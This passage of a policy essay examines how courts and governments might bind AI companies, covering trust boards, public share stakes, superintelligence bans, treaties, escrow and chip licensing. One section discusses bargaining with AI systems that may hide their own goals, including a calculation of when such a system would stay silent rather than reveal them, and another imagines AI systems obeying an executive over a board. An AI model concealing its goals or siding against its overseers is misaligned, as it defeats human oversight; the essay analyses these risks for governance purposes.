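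The trust's powers matter only if the trustees use them. In October 2026, before Anthropic went public, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. According to loops, the chief executive could break ties, so the trust's three nominees could have lost a vote to the three other directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

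On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Nobody had to break the law to reverse the decision, because the board could not run the company without the staff. If AI did most of the staff's work, a board might find it easier to enforce such a decision, but an executive whom the AI systems obeyed would also find it easier to ignore the board.

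### Shares and basic income

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, which he says would help build AI infrastructure while sharing the wealth.

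Taking shares early is attractive because the state acts while it is still clearly stronger than the companies. A 5 per cent stake with an 80 per cent chance of paying out is worth about as much as a promise of 10 per cent of profits with a 40 per cent chance. But a state that owns much of an AI company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

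Public shares do not guarantee anyone an income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, even though the fund had plenty. The following year the state's supreme court held that the dividend depended on an annual budget decision, like any other spending. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, but a basic income would lose that protection if the government stopped depending on its citizens.

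### Bans, licences and treaties

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply much earlier. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. It does well on the fourth question because prosecutors would confront a company before it had a superintelligence to use in its defense.

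A single violation could defeat the ban. Suppose 20 groups could build such a system, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in secret in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. By comparison, a tax authority that missed only 2 per cent of what people owed would be one of the best in the world. An American statute would also do little about groups abroad.

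Banning precursors lets the authorities act against a project earlier, but it also prohibits more harmless work. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Licensing is more flexible, since a regulator can approve one model and refuse the next. But the regulator has to be willing to refuse, perhaps to a company the government relies on, and it needs tests that show what a model can do before the developer finishes building it.

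An effective worldwide ban would need a treaty, and because no court can force a state to comply, other states would have to detect breaches and punish them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did provide for inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, but withdrawal did not bring back the missiles already destroyed.

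An AI treaty could similarly limit data centres and chips, which inspectors can count. Copies of a model are far easier to hide. Threats to withhold chips or trade from a country that breaks the treaty work only while that country still needs them. If one state got far ahead, the others might detect a breach and be unable to do anything about it.

### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want developers to make deals with AI systems that may have goals of their own. A developer might promise to give a system money for its own purposes, or to keep a copy of it, if the system reveals those goals or reports another system's misbehavior. In 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. It asked for nothing in return, and no AI system could sue if Anthropic broke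 the promise.

Here the AI system bears the risk that the deal won't be enforced, because once it has revealed its goals, it has little left to bargain with and the developer can retrain it. Suppose it values the reward promised for revealing them at 100, and thinks that staying silent gives it a 20 per cent chance of something worth 300. Staying silent is then worth 60, so it should accept the deal only if it thinks the developer is at least 60 per cent likely to keep its promise.

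An AI system that is offered money to cooperate may not believe the offer is real, because developers test models with invented situations and control much of what they read. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems private-law rights, which would let the system sue if the developer broke its promise. A more modest arrangement would give the money to a human trustee before the system had to cooperate. The trustee could sue without anyone having to recognise the AI as a legal person. The developer would still have to build a record of keeping such promises, so it could not freely use fake ones in tests.

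### Designs that need less from future courts

In several plans, the decisive step either happens while courts and governments are still strong or doesn't depend on them, but each plan has drawbacks.

| Design | What the courts no longer have to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or transfer shares now | Make a much richer company hand them over | Companies pay even if no windfall comes |
| Escrow | Find and seize the money | It ties up capital, and somebody has to guard it |
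| Several independent enforcers | Succeed in one particular country | More lawsuits, and conflicting rulings |
| Physical control of chips | Order a company to stop, and be obeyed | Whoever holds the controls gains great power |
| Duties before the capability exists | Confront a company that already has it | Rules may block useful and harmless systems |

In escrow, a neutral third party holds money or property until an agreed event. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it, although the guarantees have sometimes been too small. No AI company could set aside $488 billion today, but a company could instead put shares in escrow, which would grow in value as it did. Their value would still depend on the directors not moving the business elsewhere.

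Having several enforcers helps if they are independent. If charities in three countries could each sue, and each had a 50 per cent chance of collecting the full amount, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 per cent. That chance would fall towards 50 per cent if all three relied on the same evidence from the company, or if the company kept all its assets in one country. More enforcers also mean more parties who can bring a weak claim in the hope of a settlement.

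Control of chips depends least on anyone's willingness to obey. A chip could be built to stop working unless it received a new digital licence every month, so a regulator could halt a project by withholding the licence. This would not affect chips already in use, and better software might let developers manage with fewer chips. The most serious drawback is political, because a government that could switch off a dangerous project could also switch off the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party. Anyone who stole the key used to issue licences could do the same. Dividing the key between a court and a regulator would reduce that danger but also make it easier to block a shutdown in an emergency.

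Early duties are the best of these options where the harm would be irreversible, because no later payment or judgment could repair it. For sharing wealth, an immediate transfer of shares looks better than a promise of a larger sum later, unless one is confident that courts will stay strong. Both still depend on law, but they depend on it most in the next few years, when there is good evidence that it works.

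### Could planning for failure cause it?

One objection is that such planning could weaken the institutions whose failure it is meant to insure against. In Weingast's model, people resist an unlawful ruler because they expect others to resist. If officials, investors and engineers believe that courts will not bind AI companies in ten years, fewer of them will take risks to defend a court ruling now. Some remedies could also do direct damage. If a state took half of every large AI company because it no longer trusted its future courts, owners might conclude that their property was unsafe and move what they could out of the state's reach.

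Deposit insurance shows that a backup can have the opposite effect. Depositors can also cause a bank to fail by expecting it to, because they rush to withdraw their money. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. The government began insuring deposits in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Depositors had less reason to run because they knew what would happen if their bank failed.

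Escrow and early share transfers can work in much the same way, since a company gains less by defying a court that already controls the money. Plans that bypass the courts are more dangerous. If a president seized data centres by decree, arguing that judges would soon be powerless, the seizure would show everyone that judges already could not stop a president.
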